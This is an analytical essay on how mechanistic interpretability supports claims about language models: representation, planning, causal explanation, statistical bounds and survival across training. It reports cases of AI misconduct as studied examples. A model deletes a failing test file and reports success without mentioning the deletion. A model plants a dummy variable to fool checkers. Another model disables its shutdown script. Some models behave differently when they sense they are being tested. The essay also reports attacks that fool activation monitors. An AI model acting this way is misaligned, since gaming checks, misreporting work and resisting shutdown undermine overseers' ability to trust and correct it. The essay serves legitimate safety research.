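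As in the earlier work with attribution graphs, Gurnee and colleagues found signs that Claude had chosen a rhyme before writing the line. It was going to end a couplet with "coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". The model also changed the word before the rhyme to suit the new ending, which is some evidence of a plan. A simple association between neighbouring words might explain part of this change. Researchers would need similar tests with several possible routes to the same end before they could call a state a goal with much confidence.

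### Whether these states are mental

Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of raising it to 70. This avoids the common objection that only something with a mind can believe or want anything. Chalmers also suspects that there are several notions of belief, so some disputes about whether a model really believes something may be partly verbal. A person who thinks belief requires consciousness can accept every swap experiment described above and still deny that Claude believes anything about spiders.

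Gurnee and colleagues compare their results with conscious access in humans, the availability of information for speech, reasoning and the control of action. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that a neuroscientific theory, the global neuronal workspace, inspired the study. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, concludes that the findings do not settle the question.

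When the researchers removed the most active lens directions while Claude models described their own stream of consciousness, the descriptions remained coherent but became detached and mechanical. The same thing happened when the models described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The directions therefore seem to support writing about experience in general. If the removal had affected only what the models wrote about themselves, that would have been some reason to think that the reports depended on a special kind of self-knowledge.

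The answer would also depend on which theory of consciousness is true. Some theories require feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers, though Gurnee and colleagues suggest that having many layers might serve the same purpose. Others require a biological brain, which no experiment on a model's activations could show it has. Predicting the model's answers doesn't require settling this question, since a forecaster who knows that the researchers have replaced "spider" with "ant" should expect "6" whether or not the model has a mind.

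## Which interpretability claims need which kind of explanation

Knowing that a model represents "spider" helps us predict one answer, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know more. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes a case from training. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its changes broke another test. The model deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that the five tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

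The table gives four claims that someone might want to make about this behaviour.

| Claim | Example | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Why the model did something on one occasion | It deleted this file because it expected a grader to check its work. | Single-run |
| A known state is present now | It is representing a grader at this moment. | A single-run reading, with general evidence that the reading is reliable |
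| A behaviour will not occur on any input in a stated range | It will not delete test files on any task of a certain kind. | General, covering every input in the range |
| A finding survives further training | Suppressing its representation of a grader will have the same effect in the next version. | General, covering more than one network |

### Why the model deleted the file

Even if models usually delete tests because they expect a grader, Mythos Preview may have deleted this test because it thought the file was a "redundant old version", as it wrote.

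To find out, researchers could go back to the moment before the deletion, suppress the model's representation of a grader, and let the model continue. They would have to do this many times, because a language model chooses its text tokens partly at random. Suppose the model deletes the file in 80 of 100 ordinary continuations but in only 10 of 100 with the representation suppressed. If suppressing an unrelated direction of the same size makes no difference, the representation made the deletion much more likely on that occasion. Researchers who can also reuse the random choices of the original run can check whether that deletion would still have happened without the representation.

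Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a system trained to describe activations in words, which produced phrases such as "grading will check this". The verbaliser described a grader for about 10% of the text tokens, although the model never mentioned grading in writing. Anthropic says it did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected the output, so the evidence doesn't establish why the model deleted the file.

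In a second case from the same card, Mythos Preview used macros after being told not to, and added a variable named "No_macro_used=True" that did nothing in the program. The verbaliser described the variable as a signal to potential checkers. This explanation is more convincing, but much of its support comes from the code itself, since an unused variable with that name has few other purposes.

### Whether a state is present now

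Both cases bear more directly on the second claim, that the model was representing a grader. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, adapts three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. In the grader's case they are:

- Information: the pattern is correlated with the presence of a grader.
- Use: removing this information makes the model do worse at tasks that depend on it.
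- Misrepresentation: copying the pattern into a run without a grader makes the model more likely to act as if there were one.

Researchers can test these conditions on other runs and then look for the pattern in the run they want to explain. By this standard, Anthropic had evidence only that the model contained the relevant information, and even that evidence was mixed. In the deletion case, features from a sparse autoencoder suggested that the model represented its action as breaking a rule, but none indicated a grader. Anthropic trusts the verbaliser and suspects that its autoencoder was too small to have learned a grader feature. The prompt also stated where most of the model's reward would come from, so the verbaliser may have picked up information from the prompt whether or not the model was using it.

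Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 makes another claim of this kind. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal evidence indicates the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. The model could have this awareness without it being the reason for the action.

A negative result from a detector is weaker evidence than a positive one. Bailey and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs that would make a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to monitors. The monitors caught almost none of these attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time. A probe's accuracy on ordinary runs therefore doesn't measure how well it works when somebody is trying to fool it.

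### No failures in 300 prompts

One deletion would refute the third claim, but no single run can establish it. The usual evidence is a test on many prompts. Suppose researchers give a model 300 independent prompts and it never deletes a test file. If its true rate of deletion is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

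$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The researchers can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. For $n$ prompts without a failure, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so they would need about three million such prompts to lower it to one in a million.

A bound of 1% is a much weaker claim than "never". A model that deletes a test file once in 1,000 tasks would pass the test 74% of the time, but would delete about 1,000 files in a million tasks.

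The prompts also have to be independent. If researchers write 300 prompts from 15 templates, and the template alone determines whether the model fails, they have only 15 independent observations and the bound rises to 18%. The bound also depends on detecting the failures. If an evaluator misses half of them, 300 clean results give a bound of 2%. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* objects that the evaluators for that card came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

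Most importantly, the bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model deletes test files whenever a prompt mentions a deadline, and one in 10,000 prompts in that distribution mentions one. The model would pass the test 97% of the time, but it would delete files on half its tasks in a company where half the prompts mention deadlines.

A model that can recognise tests makes this problem worse, because the difference between tests and real use then affects its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes an example with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. This internal evidence weakened a claim of the third kind that the test results seemed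 to support.

### What knowing the mechanism would add

Suppose researchers discover that a model deletes test files only when an internal variable $G$ is on, and that $G$ is on for 1% of prompts. The overall rate is

$$\Pr(\text{deletion}) = \Pr(G)\Pr(\text{deletion} \mid G) + \Pr(\neg G)\Pr(\text{deletion} \mid \neg G),$$

and the last term is zero. The researchers can now test 300 prompts on which $G$ is on. If there are no deletions, the overall rate is at most about 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Without knowing about $G$, they would have needed 30,000 prompts for the same bound.

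They could also calculate a bound for a different set of prompts. If $G$ is on for 20% of a new customer's tasks, the bound becomes 0.2%, provided that $G$ leads to deletion no more often on those tasks than in the test.

All of this depends on the last term being zero, which means that the model never deletes a file without $G$. That is a claim about every input. If an unknown route leads to a deletion in one of every 200 runs without $G$, the true rate is about 50 times the supposed bound. Researchers would have to rule out every other route, including backup components. Compact proofs do this for very small networks. To conclude that deletions never happen, researchers would also have to prove that $G$ can't turn on within the stated range, or that it can't lead to a deletion there.

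Engineers can sometimes get the guarantee more easily, for example by making the test files read-only and giving the model no way to change the permissions. The model then can't delete the files, regardless of what it computes.

### Whether a finding survives further training

The simplest way to support the fourth claim is to wait for the new version and repeat the experiment. Before then, a record of past success is weak evidence. If a finding has held in three successive versions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability that it fails in the next is 63%, the solution to $(1-p)^3 = 0.05$, even if the versions are independent samples. A forecaster needs a reason to expect the mechanism to persist, such as evidence that similar training left it unchanged in other models.

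In Anthropic's work on test awareness in Mythos Preview, for example, researchers suppressed directions for recognising a test, for being monitored, and for behaving differently when observed. They found these directions in much the same way as persona vectors, and for comparison made control directions from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Suppressing test awareness made the model moderately more willing to help with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

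This supports a general causal claim about the early version they tested, in the scenarios they used. Anthropic warns that the numbers may not match those for the final model, so applying the result to the released model requires a claim of the fourth kind, which the experiment didn't test.

AllThings.How reports that suppressing test awareness increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7, which followed later in April, than in earlier models. Opus 4.7 is a separate model, so this isn't a clean test of further training, but the effect on deception apparently didn't stay small.

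It is also unclear what such results predict about real use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a commentary on an earlier system card, quotes Anthropic's suggestion that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would also wonder this in real use, and suppressing the behaviour would make the model look worse than it is. Mowshowitz says the hypothesis shouldn't be very hard to test.

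### Criteria for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four criteria for an explanation in mechanistic interpretability.

1. It is model-level, so it explains the neural network and not the larger system of tools and software around it.
2. It is ontic, so it cites things that are really in the network, not just convenient fictions that help people predict.
3. It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows the steps from input to output without gaps.
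4. It is falsifiable, so some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

The claim "Models delete more tests when they expect a grader" fails the third criterion because it reports only a correlation. "It deleted the file to get a reward" also fails, because it gives a purpose without the steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing only outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is one ideal explanation that ours should match, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of valid explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for one tiny network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts.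 They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, since they think a safety guarantee may require a more precise explanation than monitoring does.

An explanation could meet all four criteria and still not be enough for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves give one reason, which is that people deal with whole systems rather than models alone. Mythos Preview could delete a file only because other software turned its text into commands. When several models work together, an explanation of each one may not reveal how they behave jointly.

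Matt Farr and colleagues make a broader objection in *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*. They argue that safety work based on causal parts assumes both that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's methods to remain relevant as the systems become more capable, and that we can reliably draw conclusions about safety from that structure. They see Bailey and colleagues' attacks as a case of multiple realisation, because many different activations can produce the same harmful behaviour. A monitor that recognises only some of these activations will miss the behaviour when others produce it.

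Farr and colleagues support this partly with possible future scenarios, so their argument is better evidence that such monitors could fail than of how often they will. The problem is most serious for the third and fourth claims. An explanation of why one file disappeared doesn't need to cover every way a model could delete a file.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers also disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now prefers proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models where success would be evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. Nanda cites the team's experience with sparse autoencoders as a reason for the change. The team had predicted that a classifier built on an autoencoder's features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but this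 was mostly false.

The team also tries simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. This result, obtained without examining the model's activations, was good evidence for a general explanation of the behaviour in that setting.

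The best objection to Nanda is that success on a task can replace understanding as the aim. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that researchers who study a model's internals have to do extra work, yet compete with easier methods that ignore the internals. The work that continues is then whatever scored well, which may have explained little. Nanda accepts that a proxy task can mislead, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. He answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For instance, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. That is a good answer for the first two claims, where researchers can plant the right answer in advance. It is less convincing for the fourth, because a method that finds planted goals in today's models may fail on later ones.

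Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious aim of fully understanding how networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that this would help researchers choose between hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is scheming. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it, which the fourth claim requires.

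Gao points to recent progress in finding smaller circuits. The circuit for the Mary and John task has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,600 channels. Gao's team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team also used a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text instead of over one task. But they trained new, sparsely connected models for this purpose, and Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing models.

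The most serious reply to Gao's post comes from a commenter, who argues that AI systems contain more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. To answer even one question perfectly, a person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The same difficulty arises in showing that a model never deletes a file without $G$. If Gao settles for answers that are only more robust than today's, the commenter sees little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter adds that components that compensate for one another make even these answers hard to get in practice.

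The commenter still wants researchers to pursue most of the projects Gao recommends, and Nanda doesn't rule out that more ambitious goals could succeed with time and investment. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures Gao and others have devised.
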